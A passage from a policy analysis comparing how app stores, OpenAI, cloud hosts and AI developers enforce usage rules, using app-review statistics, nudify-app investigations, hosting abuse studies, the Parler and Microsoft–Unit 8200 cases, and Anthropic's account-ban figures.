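AI developers have rough equivalents of all three tools. Apple can add a permission check itself, however, because the phone's operating system controls access to the camera and the contact list. Anthropic would have to ask Pellworth to add one, because Pellworth's own software controls whether the agent can send a rejection.

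### What the stores' figures leave out

Apple's latest full-year figures come from its *2025 App Store Transparency Report*, and its 2024 figures come from 9to5Mac's *Apple shares full App Store Transparency Report for 2024*. Google's figures for both years come from Mobile Marketing Reads' *Google blocked 1.75 million policy-violating apps and banned 80,000 developers*.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
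| Submissions Apple reviewed | 7,771,599 | 9,100,620 |
| Submissions Apple rejected | 1,931,400 | 2,093,244 |
| Apps Google blocked before publication | 2.36 million | 1.75 million |
| Developer accounts Google banned | 158,000 | 80,000 |

Apple rejected 23% of submissions in 2025. A maker can fix a rejected app and submit it again, and Apple approved 387,087 submissions after first rejecting them, so 23% is not the share of apps it kept out.

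Most rejections also had little to do with danger. Apple cited the performance section of its guidelines, which mainly covers crashes, unfinished features and inaccurate descriptions, for 1,354,418 submissions. It cited the safety section for 151,159, or about 7% of rejected submissions. Some dangerous apps may be among those cited for performance, since that section also bans hidden features.

Apple removed 166,899 apps that were already in the store. It cited fraud for 90,608 of them and its design rules for another 72,271, as part of a clean-up of outdated apps. It cited the rule against sexual and pornographic content for only 360.

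Google's count of blocked apps fell by about a quarter in 2025. According to Engadget's *Google Play used AI to help block 1.75 million bad apps*, Google believes its defences are deterring people from submitting harmful apps. That may be right, but the count would also fall if harmful apps had become harder to recognise. For example, a count of 1.5 million blocked apps could mean that 100,000 harmful apps got through, if makers submitted 1.6 million, or that 500,000 did, if they submitted 2 million and disguised them better.

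The stores do not publish the share of harmful apps they miss, and they could not easily calculate it. Outsiders can estimate it roughly by testing apps that have passed review. Their results depend heavily on whether the store can use software to enforce the rule being tested.

### Rules the phone can enforce

In October 2018, Google announced that an app could request access to a user's call log or text messages only if it needed them for its main purpose, as a default messaging app does. Google began enforcing the rule in early 2019. An Android app must list the permissions it wants in a file that Google can read, so Google could find every app that requested this access without working out what each one did with the data.

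Google reported in its review of 2019 that the number of apps with access to this data had fallen by 98%, and that the remaining 2% needed it for their core function. This is a far larger effect than any drug label or payment rule achieved, but the figure is Google's own and counts permissions rather than privacy violations. Some makers of backup and call-recording apps complained that the rule had broken useful features.

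Apple's App Tracking Transparency, introduced in April 2021, combines a technical limit with a written rule. Every iPhone has an advertising identifier, a code that lets companies recognise the same person in different apps. Apps must now ask users for permission before tracking them. If a user refuses, the phone gives the app a string of zeros instead of the code. Apple's rules also forbid the app to track the user by other means, but the phone cannot fully prevent that.

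*Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues, 2022) compared versions of 1,759 iPhone apps from before and after the change. It concluded that Apple had made it harder to track individuals, because apps could no longer get the identifier without permission. But the apps contained about as many tracking tools as before, and many still collected details of the device that a company could combine into a "fingerprint". The researchers found that some apps used code on a server to work out a shared identifier from such details, which broke Apple's rules.

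### Rules that rest on the maker's word

Since December 2020, Apple has required app makers to fill in and publish a privacy label, a summary of what data an app collects and why. About a fifth of the apps that Kollnig and colleagues studied declared that they collected no data, but 80% of these contained at least one tracking tool. Some of those tools might have been inactive, but about 69% of these apps contacted a known tracking company when the researchers first opened them.

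In *Lalaine* (2023), Xiao, Li and colleagues compared the privacy labels of 5,102 iPhone apps with the data the apps actually handled. Wrong labels were widespread, with some omitting a type of data and others giving the wrong purpose for collecting it. Google's version, the data safety section, has similar problems. For *See No Evil* (2023), Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, compared the data safety sections of 40 popular apps with the apps' privacy policies and found discrepancies in nearly 80% of them. Mozilla only compared the two sets of statements with each other, so it could not tell which was true.

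App makers can get a label wrong by mistake, because they commonly add ready-made code from other companies to show advertisements or count users, and may not know everything it collects. Apple still makes them responsible for that code, much as Anthropic makes Pellworth responsible for what its agent does. The rule gives careful app makers a reason to check the code, but doesn't help them understand it.

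Children's apps are a more serious case, because US law requires a parent's consent before an online service collects personal information from a child under 13. Reyes, Wijesekera and colleagues (2018), in *"Won't Somebody Think of the Children?"*, ran 5,855 popular free children's apps on modified Android phones and recorded what data the apps sent. Google had admitted these apps to a family programme that required members to affirm that they followed the law. The researchers found that a majority of the apps were potentially breaking that law, mostly because of other companies' code.

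The study also contains a close precedent for AI usage policies. Some advertising and analytics companies prohibited the use of their code in children's apps in their contracts and left app makers to comply, yet 19% of the apps used such code to collect identifiers or other personal information. Many of the other companies offered a setting that turned tracking off for children, but most apps did not use it or failed to pass it on correctly. A supplier that wants builders to use a safeguard might therefore do better to switch it on by default.

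Google had tried to limit tracking on Android by giving advertisers an identifier that users could reset. But 66% of the 3,454 apps that shared this identifier also sent one that users could not reset, so a company receiving both could still recognise the person after a reset.

After the study, Google tightened its rules. From September 2019, apps for children could show advertisements only from networks that had certified that they met Google's requirements. Google still relied on companies' own assurances, but now needed them from a few dozen networks rather than thousands of app makers. In *Are iPhones Really Better for Privacy?* (2022), Kollnig and others examined 24,000 Android and iPhone apps from 2020 and still found tracking widespread in both stores, even in apps for children. In late 2021, Google also began replacing the advertising identifier with zeros for Android users who opted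 out, as Apple had done.

Age ratings also depend largely on the maker's answers to a questionnaire. In October 2026, the Tech Transparency Project, a research group that investigates technology companies, reported that it had set up accounts for an imaginary 13-year-old boy, with parental controls that allowed only apps rated suitable for his age. With those accounts, the group could still download dozens of apps that undressed people in photographs, because their makers had given them low age ratings.

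### "Nudify" apps that passed review

These "nudify" apps are a useful test of review because both stores ban them and a tester can find out in a few minutes whether an app breaks the rule. In January 2026, Tech Transparency Project's *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores* identified 55 on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store, with 38 in both. The testers uploaded AI-generated pictures of clothed women and asked each app to undress the women or put their faces on nude bodies.

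Many of the apps were presented as ordinary photo or video editors. One of them, DreamFace, prohibited sexually explicit content in its terms but made a nude video when the testers asked for one. A reviewer who checked only that the app worked as described could have approved it in good faith.

*Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe* (Daffalla, Chao and Zeng, 2026), a study by researchers at Cornell and Georgetown, tested this kind of app more systematically by auditing apps that put one person's face on another's body. According to Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores*, 109 of the 155 apps tested could create a fake nude, and another 16 refused only some of the attempts. The other 30, about a fifth, refused consistently.

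Reviewers could have run the same test. If Apple spent ten more minutes on each of the 9.1 million submissions it reviewed in 2025, it would need about 760 more full-time staff. Testing only the apps that edit pictures of people would require far fewer staff. The stores' failure to catch these apps therefore reflects what reviewers tried more than the limits of review.

Some makers seem not to have known what their apps could do. The Polish company behind a "dress up" app told the Tech Transparency Project that it had not intended the app for this, and released a stricter Android version the same day. Another maker, which had built its app on xAI's model Grok, said it "had no idea" the model could produce such extreme content, according to 9to5Mac's *New report claims App Store search suggestions and ads steered users*. The maker promised to tighten its settings, but a test before release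 would have revealed the problem sooner.

Other makers deceived the reviewers. Gangwar (2026), in *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store*, relays a *Wired* report on a network of more than 400 apps and websites that posed as language tutors, workout coaches and pet-photo editors. Each app contacted a server that controlled whether the app showed its harmless version or a hidden deepfake generator. One trigger for showing the generator was apparently arriving through an explicit advertisement on Meta's platforms, which a reviewer would not do. Apple said that "these apps complied with our rules when we reviewed them" and that the makers replaced the content afterwards.

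#### How the stores responded

| Month (2026) | What outsiders reported | What the stores did |
|---|---|---|
| January | 47 apps at Apple, 55 at Google | Apple said it removed 28; Google removed 31 |
| April | About 40% of the apps that searches such as "nudify" returned could undress women | Apple removed 15, gave six makers 14 days to fix theirs and found no violation in seven |
| July | San Francisco's city attorney demanded action over 13 apps | Apple removed three and began closing their makers' accounts |
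| October | 135 apps available to a 13-year-old's accounts | Apple tightened its rules; Google suspended apps and restricted search terms |
| November | The network of more than 400 apps and websites | Apple removed 19 apps; Google also removed some |

The April findings are from *TTP Report* (2026) by Campaign for Accountability, the watchdog that runs the Tech Transparency Project. Tate's *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action* (2026) reported the letters in July, and InternetUA's *Apple та Google мають видаляти додатки для оголення зображень людей* (2026) gave Apple's reply. The number of apps Apple removed in November is from AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026).

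Apple says it has also rejected and removed many such apps on its own initiative, but the removals in the table all came after someone else had tested the apps. In the payment networks, brand owners did similar work by buying counterfeit goods and complaining to the banks. A software company did this to protect its own sales, but the women in these photographs may never learn which app someone used.

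The stores also have a financial reason not to review apps too strictly. They take up to 30% of what users spend inside an app, and in April the watchdog found that both stores were showing advertisements for nudify apps. By October, the apps it had found in its latest investigation had earned $3.9 billion and been downloaded 5.5 billion times. Those totals include every use of the apps, most of it probably harmless, so they do not measure how many people made nude images, but they do suggest that a strict store would have to act against some popular and profitable products.

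Apple changed its guidelines on 16 October 2026 (Mendes, 2026, *Apple's new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification*), three days after the watchdog asked it for comment. Apps with user content must now prevent and remove intimate images made without consent, including AI-generated ones (Rechsteiner, 2026, *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes*). Apple also added a rule threatening to expel developers who hide an app's purpose during review. It already banned hidden features and expelled people who tricked its reviewers, so the new rule's main effect may be to make the existing threat clearer.

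The threat of removal is weak against an operator with many apps. An operator with hundreds of apps and websites loses little when Apple removes 19 of them, so L is small in the deterrence condition p × L > g. Expelling the operator would raise L, but only if Apple could connect its accounts and recognise it when it applied for new ones.

These investigations can't show that review is useless, because the testers searched for the worst apps and did not see the ones that Apple and Google had turned away. Without review, the stores would probably have more nudify apps, and developers might advertise them openly. But an app's presence in a store is poor evidence that anyone has tested it for a particular harm.

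### How OpenAI reviewed applications, and why it stopped

In the early years of OpenAI's API, a firm like Pellworth would have needed OpenAI's approval before publishing an app, according to *Going Live with OpenAI-Powered Apps*, a chapter of a Packt developers' handbook. OpenAI required approval to prevent deliberate and accidental misuse and to plan for the computing power the app would need.

According to the changelog in its usage policies, OpenAI clarified in February 2021 that it did not allow generators of tweets or Instagram posts. In March, it added detailed requirements for uses that it judged case by case, and by November it also had a list of uses that it would almost always approve. Builders could therefore often predict OpenAI's decision before they applied.

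Some developers who disagreed with OpenAI's decisions switched to other models. Jason Rohrer, a game designer, ran Project December, a site where people could create chatbots that imitated anyone, including the dead. In 2021, OpenAI asked him to filter and monitor the conversations. He refused and lost access to OpenAI's GPT-3 model, but kept the site running on other models.

OpenAI (2021) removed the waiting list for its API in November 2021, when tens of thousands of developers were already using it. It said its safety work allowed it to review applications before they went live, and that it expected to simplify the process as its safeguards improved. In March 2022 it reorganised its rules under the name "App Review", and in June it sorted them by type of application.

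From 25 October 2022, builders still had to register but no longer had to wait for approval. OpenAI's registration form said they could launch as soon as they submitted it, provided that they followed the policies and supplied IDs for their end users. The form asked for a description of about two sentences and a screen recording of less than two minutes. Pellworth could have met the recording requirement with a video of a recruiter carefully reading one CV.

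Two weeks later, on 9 November, OpenAI dropped registration too and said it would look for violations using automated and manual methods. A builder quoted its explanation in the forum thread *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*. OpenAI expected the change to be "more effective at preventing misuse while reducing up-front friction for developers". In March 2023, a spokesperson told TechCrunch that OpenAI had approved the overwhelming majority of apps under the old system and that its monitoring had improved greatly. The spokesperson said builders had queued for a decision on an idea, whereas OpenAI could now investigate the traffic of apps in use.

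These are reasonable arguments, but a high approval rate does not prove that the review did nothing. If builders knew that OpenAI would refuse a tweet generator, most would not have applied to launch one, and the review would have prevented misuse while rejecting almost nobody. But if nearly all builders were harmless anyway, OpenAI was delaying thousands of them for little benefit. Comparing misuse before and after the change could settle this, but OpenAI has not published such a comparison.

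OpenAI's own experience offers some support for monitoring apps in use. *Lessons Learned on Language Model Safety and Misuse* (2022) explains that OpenAI first aimed its rules at dangers that research had predicted, such as misleading political content. The company then found misuse it had planned for less, including spam for dubious medical products and racist role-play. A reviewer working from a list of predicted dangers might have missed both.

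Ending the review also removed one place where builders could find out what was allowed. In the same forum thread, someone asked whether builders could now offer apps that required users to supply their own API keys. Another member replied that people had discussed this before but they were still unsure.

### Prior approval returns for resellers

The policy that took effect on 20 November 2026 requires prior approval for businesses that let other people use OpenAI's models directly, which OpenAI calls model-access intermediaries. It also sets out approval requirements for national security and law enforcement uses. Ordinary builders still need no permission to launch. Pellworth might need approval if it added a text box that let employers send the model any request, though the policy does not define exactly what counts as direct access.

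OpenAI's policy gives no specific reason for the rule on intermediaries, but two are likely. If 5,000 customers reach a model through one reseller's account, OpenAI may be unable to tell them apart, and a builder it has barred could return as one of them. There are also far fewer resellers than builders, so OpenAI can examine each one, for example by asking how the reseller checks its customers' identity and handles complaints.

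This arrangement is closer to how Visa and Mastercard use acquirers than to how Apple reviews apps. OpenAI approves the intermediary and can withdraw its approval if the intermediary serves too many violators. The requirement is only two weeks old, so we don't yet know whether OpenAI will do so.

### Directories of GPTs, apps and connectors

OpenAI has also run its own stores. In January 2024, it opened the GPT Store, a directory of GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that anyone can customise by writing instructions. OpenAI banned GPTs designed for romantic companionship, but *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) reports that a search for "girlfriend" returned several chatbots that offered it. These GPTs were easy to find because their names made the banned use obvious.

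*Towards Safer Chatbots* (Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues, 2025) tested what GPTs did as well as how they described themselves. The researchers sent automated prompts to 782 GPTs for romance, cybersecurity and academic work, three areas where violations seemed likely. About 59% gave at least one answer that appeared to break OpenAI's policies. The share in the whole store was probably lower because of how the researchers chose the GPTs. They traced most of the violations to the underlying model rather than to anything makers had added. OpenAI could therefore have prevented many of them by changing its model, which GPT makers could not do.

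Some GPTs also use Actions, which send data to an outside service and bring back a result. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024) examined 119,274 GPTs and 4,592 Actions from OpenAI's store and others. Nearly half of the Actions collected at least five types of data, and some asked for passwords, which OpenAI prohibits. Only 5.8% of the Actions clearly disclosed what they collected. OpenAI had relied on makers to describe their own products, as Apple does with its privacy labels.

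OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* (2025) now cover Actions as well as the apps and connectors available in ChatGPT. A developer who wants a public listing has to submit the product and may not hide any of its functions. OpenAI can test the product at any time and can refuse or remove it for any reason, though the developer can appeal. But OpenAI does not promise to monitor listed products, and it holds developers solely responsible for them.

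The terms also bar these products from transferring money and from handling payment card data or medical records covered by US health-privacy law. OpenAI can better enforce such limits here than on the API, because ChatGPT sends each request to the outside service and receives the reply. However, OpenAI still cannot see what that service does with the data.

To let recruiters ask ChatGPT for their shortlists, Pellworth would have to submit a connector for review before OpenAI would list it. But it could launch its agent, which ranks and rejects applicants, through the API without submitting anything.

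## Can a supplier enforce rules on activity it barely sees? Evidence from cloud hosting

A cloud or hosting provider has nothing to review in advance, because it rents out a server before the customer has put anything on it. Afterwards, it mostly does not look at what the server holds, so it has to enforce its acceptable use policy without seeing most of what customers do. Anthropic has the same problem in enforcing its rule on human review.

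### What a provider notices by itself

For *Behind the Curtain*, Stivala, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2025) interviewed staff at 24 hosting companies and web agencies about how they handle reports of security problems on customers' sites. Most of the companies monitored network traffic, memory use and similar signals to keep their service running. A sudden flood of outgoing traffic may alert an operator that a server is attacking someone. But a fake bank login page uses hardly any computing power, and the owner of one hosting company said "our infrastructure does not care about phishing". Only a few companies checked the security of customers' sites on their own initiative.

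Providers also know what each customer buys and how it pays, so a stolen credit card can reveal an account opened for fraud. For most other violations, they depend on complaints from victims, security companies, copyright owners and the police, or on newspaper reports.

### One complaint, from report to outcome

Suppose a criminal breaks into Pellworth's website, which runs on AWS, and adds a page that imitates a bank's login screen. Going by AWS's *Abuse reporting FAQs* and AWS's *Abuse notice FAQs*, the bank's complaint would proceed like this:

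1. The bank fills in a form with the page's address, the time it saw the page and its reasons for considering the page abusive. AWS sends an automatic confirmation.
2. AWS staff review the report, ask the bank for more information if they need it, and work out which customer was using the IP address at that time.
3. AWS emails the report to Pellworth, which can fix the problem, ask for more time or dispute the complaint. AWS warns that it may block resources or suspend the account if it gets no answer within 24 hours.
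4. Pellworth deletes the page and tells AWS what it has done to prevent a repeat.
5. If Pellworth can't or won't remove the page, AWS tries to disable only the server or storage that holds it. Pellworth can ask for access back in order to fix the problem.
6. AWS tells the bank when it has resolved the report, but not who the customer was.

Cloudflare's *Abuse report obligations* also gives customers 24 hours to reply. The process suits Pellworth, which never wanted the page. But a criminal who had rented the server himself could delete the page within a day and put it up again at another provider.

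Most of the companies that Stivala and colleagues interviewed promptly took down phishing pages, malware and illegal material, but left the customer to fix the weakness that had let the criminal in. If Pellworth's site ran on outdated software, a typical host would remove the fake login page and perhaps email Pellworth about the software. Until Pellworth updated it, another criminal could get in the same way.

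The hosts gave practical reasons for this. Hosting fees are too low to cover the time it takes to repair a customer's site. One interviewee worked in a unit of about 50 people with hundreds of thousands of clients. Some hosts feared being held liable if they changed a customer's code and broke the site. Several had contracts that excluded maintenance, and considered their duty done once they had told the customer about the problem. Sceptics expect similar problems with supplier terms.

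### Do abuse notices speed up the clean-up?

*Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?* (Vasek and Moore, 2012) describes an experiment in autumn 2011 with websites that people had reported to StopBadware, a non-profit, for spreading malware. Vasek and Moore sent notices about some of the sites and none about others. Within a day, 32% of the sites with a detailed notice were clean, compared with 13% of those without one. After 16 days, the figures were 62% and 45%.

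The notice worked only if it described the infection in detail. A notice with minimal information worked about as well as no notice, and a second notice from another sender added nothing. *Uncovering the Role of Support Infrastructure in Clickbait PDF Campaigns* (2024) describes a later field test with PDF files that lure people to harmful sites. Hosts again removed significantly more of the reported files than of the files in the control group.

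So a provider that sees very little can still get harmful material removed if an outsider can see and document it. Even then, more than a third of the malware sites were still infected after 16 days. Reports of weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet are less effective. In the earlier studies that Stivala and colleagues cite, response and repair rates averaged only 20% to 30%.

A rejected warehouse applicant would struggle to write the kind of notice that worked, because she has no web address or log file to send to Anthropic. She only suspects that nobody read her CV.

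### What the provider sets up for its customers

In *Herding Vulnerable Cats*, Tajalizadehkhoob, van Goethem and colleagues (2017) tried to measure how much a provider influences its customers' security, including the part that the shared responsibility model leaves to customers. They studied shared hosting, in which many customers' websites run on one server and the provider keeps administrative control.

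The researchers scanned 442,684 websites hosted by 1,259 providers in 82 countries for 15 signs of security effort, such as up-to-date software. They reduced the 15 signs to four kinds of effort using factor analysis, which groups measurements that tend to rise and fall together. For each kind, they then calculated how much of the variation between sites depended on which provider hosted them.

| Kind of security effort | Example | Variation explained by the provider |
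|---|---|---|
| Server infrastructure | Current web server software | 27% |
| Web applications | Current version of WordPress | 20% |
| Content | Limits on what a page may load | 8% |
| Site owner's practices | Protected cookies | 7% |

The 20% is notable because customers often install and update applications such as WordPress themselves. After adjusting for size and the other kinds of effort, the researchers also estimated that the best tenth of providers for web application security would have less than a quarter as many phishing sites as the worst tenth. The link between web application security and malware was much weaker. Together, the four kinds of effort explained 19% of the variation in phishing that provider size did not explain, and 10% of the equivalent variation in malware.

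These are correlations, which may arise because careful site owners choose careful providers. The researchers also measured security on one sample of sites and counted abuse on others. But they found signs of how a provider can influence customers it does not watch. At most providers, fewer than a fifth of sites used a setting that protects cookies from theft, but at nine providers 80% did. Three of the nine answered the researchers' questions, and two said they sometimes switched the setting on for customers.

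Anthropic could use defaults in a similar way, by giving builders sample agent code that requires a person to approve each rejection. Pellworth could remove that step, but it would have to decide to do so.

### A host that ignored most complaints

People in the security industry call a host "bulletproof" if it knowingly ignores complaints. In September 2020, Dutch investigators raided a hosting company with this reputation and copied its records. Bijmans, van Eeten and van Wegberg (2026), in *Tickets to Hide*, analysed the 1.3 million abuse reports the company had received since August 2011. They could link only 2.6% of the reports to a notice from the company to the customer responsible.

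| Subject of the report | Reports | Led to a notice |
|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse or other harmful content | 9,247 | 45.6% |
| Spam | 40,118 | 19.0% |
| Control of hijacked computers, or floods of traffic | 9,480 | 11.1% |
| Malware, phishing or password guessing | 146,572 | 8.6% |
| Scanning for weak computers, or comment spam | 68,546 | 3.9% |
| Copyright or trademarks | 1,000,730 | 0.4% |

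Industry guidelines treat phishing as more urgent than spam, but the company acted on spam reports more than twice as often because of Spamhaus, an organisation whose blocklists many email services use. If a host ignores a listing, Spamhaus can extend it from one address to the host's whole network, which stops innocent customers from sending email too. After this happened in 2011, the company complained to the customer responsible that "thousands of people can't email because of you". About 60% of Spamhaus's spam reports led to a notice, while automated reports from Fail2Ban, a program that blocks repeated failed logins, rarely did.

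The company responded to other threats to its business in the same way. It passed on complaints from Level 3, a network that exchanged traffic with it and could have disconnected it. It also acted for the Dutch copyright watchdog BREIN, telling customers that "we cannot afford problems with these people". As the Dutch government put more pressure on hosts over child abuse material, the company launched a website for takedown requests, and 94% of the reports submitted there led to a notice.

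The host knew about hundreds of thousands of violations, so poor visibility was not its problem. It began to take a violation seriously when someone could penalize it for ignoring one. Card networks get similar results by fining the acquirer for what a merchant sells.

The findings come from a single company with an unusually bad record, and someone had probably deleted some of its emails. A notice also does not prove that the customer removed anything. The company made the least effort it could get away with, but Bijmans and colleagues hesitate to call it bulletproof because they found little sign that it had set out to help criminals.

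#### Renting through a reseller

Many of the company's worst customers were resellers, which rent servers and sublet them to their own customers. One of them offered "offshore" servers and drew more than 18,000 reports about malware, phishing and password guessing, but the company never terminated it. When the company passed on complaints about spam, one reseller answered, "we can't control every client".

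In December 2014, the company switched off all of another reseller's servers, accusing it of selling bulletproof hosting. The reseller replied that it had never received any reports about those servers. That may well have been true, since the company had forwarded only a handful of the reports about this customer. After some argument, the two resumed business.

Abusers can also hide behind hosts with good reputations. Bijmans and colleagues cite Alrwais and others, who found that in 2016 about 80% of the addresses on Spamhaus's blocklist belonged to blocks that a provider had assigned to someone else. About half of those belonged to clients of legitimate providers. *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022) adds that some offshore resellers claim to use the infrastructure of large, heavily abused hosts. The large host then sees one paying customer, the reseller, while the spam comes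 from one of the reseller's own customers.

In 2019, Noroozian and others studied records that police had seized from a different bulletproof host. The host used servers from hundreds of legitimate providers, so losing any one provider hardly mattered. But its profit margins were thin, and the researchers thought even a small rise in costs might ruin it. OpenAI's new approval rule for resellers of its models could similarly raise costs if OpenAI makes resellers check their customers.

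### Parler: a customer whose violations were public

Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, said in its guidelines that it preferred to keep removals of posts and members "to the absolute minimum". It had used AWS since June 2018 and claimed 15 million accounts by January 2021. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021) describes how AWS came to remove it.

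AWS could read Parler's posts without looking inside its servers, because anyone with an account could see them. AWS told the court that it received reports of posts inciting violence around the time of the November 2020 election, and that it repeatedly raised such posts with Parler over the following weeks. On 6 January 2021, supporters of Donald Trump stormed the US Capitol. Three days later, AWS wrote that Parler "does not have an effective process to comply" with AWS's terms. AWS suspended the whole service the following night.

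Parler did not deny that some posts broke AWS's policy. It admitted to a backlog of about 26,000 posts that might have encouraged violence, and blamed the backlog on a rush of new users after Twitter banned Trump. It said that AWS knew it was working on moderation and had seemed keen to expand their business together. It also argued that AWS had to give it 30 days to fix any breach, and that AWS had acted to help Twitter, where users posted similar content.

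The judge refused to order AWS to restore Parler's service while the case continued, but she did not make a final ruling on Parler's claims. AWS did not host Twitter's main feed, so it could not have suspended that feed. The contract provided for 30 days' notice in some cases, but another clause let AWS suspend or terminate immediately if Parler was in breach.

Parler told the court that it faced "extinction". Ten days after the suspension, it had only a bare-bones website that relied on a Russian-owned service (Rosenblatt, 2021, *Parler loses early legal battle to get its Trump-friendly social network back*). It returned in mid-February, after about five weeks, with a smaller American host, SkySilk. Apple and Google had also removed its app in January. Apple readmitted it in May, after Parler agreed to hide from iPhone users any posts it classed as hateful. People could still choose to view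 those posts on Parler's website.

AWS's warnings had not cleared the backlog, and its suspension kept Parler's users off the service for weeks. Apple, which offered Parler a way back into the App Store, prompted the clearest lasting change, but Parler made that change only where Apple could check it.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military: a known customer with hidden data

On 6 August 2025, the *Guardian* reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The unit had intercepted millions of everyday calls in Gaza and the West Bank. It kept the recordings in a closed-off part of Azure and analysed them with AI, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Restricts Israel Defense Ministry’s Azure Access After Surveillance Report*. Microsoft's standard terms forbid customers from using its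 technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

Microsoft knew who the customer was and roughly how much it was buying. In February, the Associated Press used internal Microsoft data to report that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft products had risen steeply after the Hamas attack of October 2023 (Manila Bulletin, *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products*, 2025). In May, Microsoft said it had found no evidence so far that the military had used its products to harm people in Gaza. This offered little reassurance, because Microsoft could not see much of what the military did with those products.

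After the *Guardian* article, Microsoft opened a new review. Its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had not opened the files of its customer, the Israeli defence ministry. Investigators searched Microsoft's own financial records, documents, emails and messages. They found support for parts of the story, including records of the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. On 25 September, Microsoft announced that it had disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions. Smith thanked the *Guardian*, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not obtain because of its privacy commitments.

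By then the unit had apparently moved the recordings out of the Netherlands, within days of the August article, according to *Guardian* excerpts in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Intelligence sources said it planned to use AWS next. Neither the military nor Amazon commented on this. The military has long maintained that its intelligence work follows international law, and a government may well think that a foreign company should not decide how it gathers intelligence.

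Microsoft enforced its rule against a large and politically important customer. But 50 days passed between the article and the announcement, and the customer left within the first few days. If it moved to AWS as planned, the surveillance continued there. Microsoft also kept its other work for Israel, including cybersecurity, so the ministry lost only some of the services it bought.

### How low visibility weakens the threat

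In the deterrence condition p × L > g, p is the chance that someone notices the violation and reports it with evidence, that the provider then acts on the report, and that it cuts the customer off instead of accepting a promise to improve. If the chances of these three steps are, for example, 30%, 50% and 20%, then p is 3%, and the loss from being cut off (L) has to be more than 33 times the gain from the violation (g).

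Even if switching models would cost Pellworth $400,000, its expected loss from breaking the rule would then be only $12,000. Dropping human review would gain it $40,000, so it would still profit from breaking the rule.

The records of the Dutch host suggest that p can be far lower. Over nine years, 3,114 of its customers drew at least one abuse report, and Bijmans and colleagues identified four terminations for abuse, or about one for every 780 of those customers. All four were for floods of traffic that harmed the company's own network. A well-run provider would do better, but a spammer can replace a server for a few dollars, so L is tiny as well.

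With a customer like Parler, the probability that the supplier detects violations, p, can rise to nearly one within days. Reporters and campaigners were already reading Parler's posts, and a single decision by AWS affected all 15 million accounts. If the same people had been spread across 100,000 small forums, AWS would have needed 100,000 decisions, most of them about forums no journalist had visited. Suppliers may therefore enforce their rules mainly against customers who are in the news, even if obscure ones behave worse.

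Even a famous customer can hide what it does, as Unit 8200 did until someone talked. Pellworth could hide more easily because it is obscure. Anthropic would most likely hear about the unread CVs from a disgruntled recruiter at the supermarket chain, but she would have to know about Anthropic's rule and whom to tell.

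## What AI developers' enforcement has changed so far

An AI developer can see more than a cloud host, because it or its cloud partner processes the text of every request. But for years, developers published their rules and said little about how they enforced them. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compared the usage policies of 30 developers as of April 2024 and counted 127 distinct restrictions. Anthropic's policy contained 69 of them, the most of any developer. OpenAI's contained 46, and that of the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi, contained six.

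Stanford researchers had examined ten leading developers the year before. According to Klyman, all ten published their restrictions, but only three disclosed how they enforced them, and only two gave users any justification when enforcing them. Klyman expected the policies to influence companies more than individuals because companies worry more about legal risk, but he studied the documents, not customers' behavior.

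Developers have become more open since then. Anthropic and OpenAI both list the penalties they may impose and let customers appeal, and Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans.

### Anthropic's ban figures

The series begins with the second half of 2024, in figures from Anthropic (2025), and the latest figures are from Anthropic (2026).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals that succeeded |
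|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Anthropic's bans rose nearly eightfold in the first half of 2026, but we can't infer from this whether builders behaved better or worse, because the total combines people who chat with Claude and firms that build on its API. The total also counts accounts, so a spammer who opens 1,000 accounts can add 1,000 bans, while a builder with 10,000 end users may add only one.

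The ban figures also combine safety violations with other breaches. In mid-2025, Anthropic said it banned accounts for violating its usage policy. By January 2026, its description also covered breaches of its consumer and commercial terms and of its rules on which countries it serves. Anthropic may have started counting more kinds of ban, or it may only have described the same count more fully. Either way, the total now includes bans for signing up from an unsupported country along with bans for writing malware.

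The share of appeals that succeeded more than tripled in the latest period, which suggests that Anthropic was banning more people by mistake. If 10.6% of all bans were wrong, that would be about 1.2 million accounts. The true number is probably lower, because there was about one appeal for every 29 bans, and a spammer has little reason to appeal the ban of a throwaway account. But some innocent users may not have appealed either.

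It would be more useful to know how many API customers Anthropic warned, and how many of those then stopped breaking the rules. Anthropic bases its warnings to API customers on "ongoing thresholds of violative behavior across their entire API account". It may therefore never warn a builder who has one abusive end user among thousands. Pellworth would probably not get a warning for leaving CVs unread either, because its requests to the model would not show that it had done so.

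### Checking who the customer is

In 2025, OpenAI began asking some API customers to prove who they were before they could use certain models. The current process, according to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, works like this:

1. OpenAI prompts the customer to verify, and says whether it needs to check the business, a person's identity or both.
2. The business gives its legal name and address, describes its activities or planned use of OpenAI's products, and supplies a tax number and official documents if OpenAI asks for them.
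3. OpenAI may compare these with official registers and screen the business for risk.
4. For an identity check, someone photographs a government-issued ID and, if asked, takes a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organisation.
5. OpenAI approves the application, declines it or asks for more information. A customer it declines keeps the access it already had.

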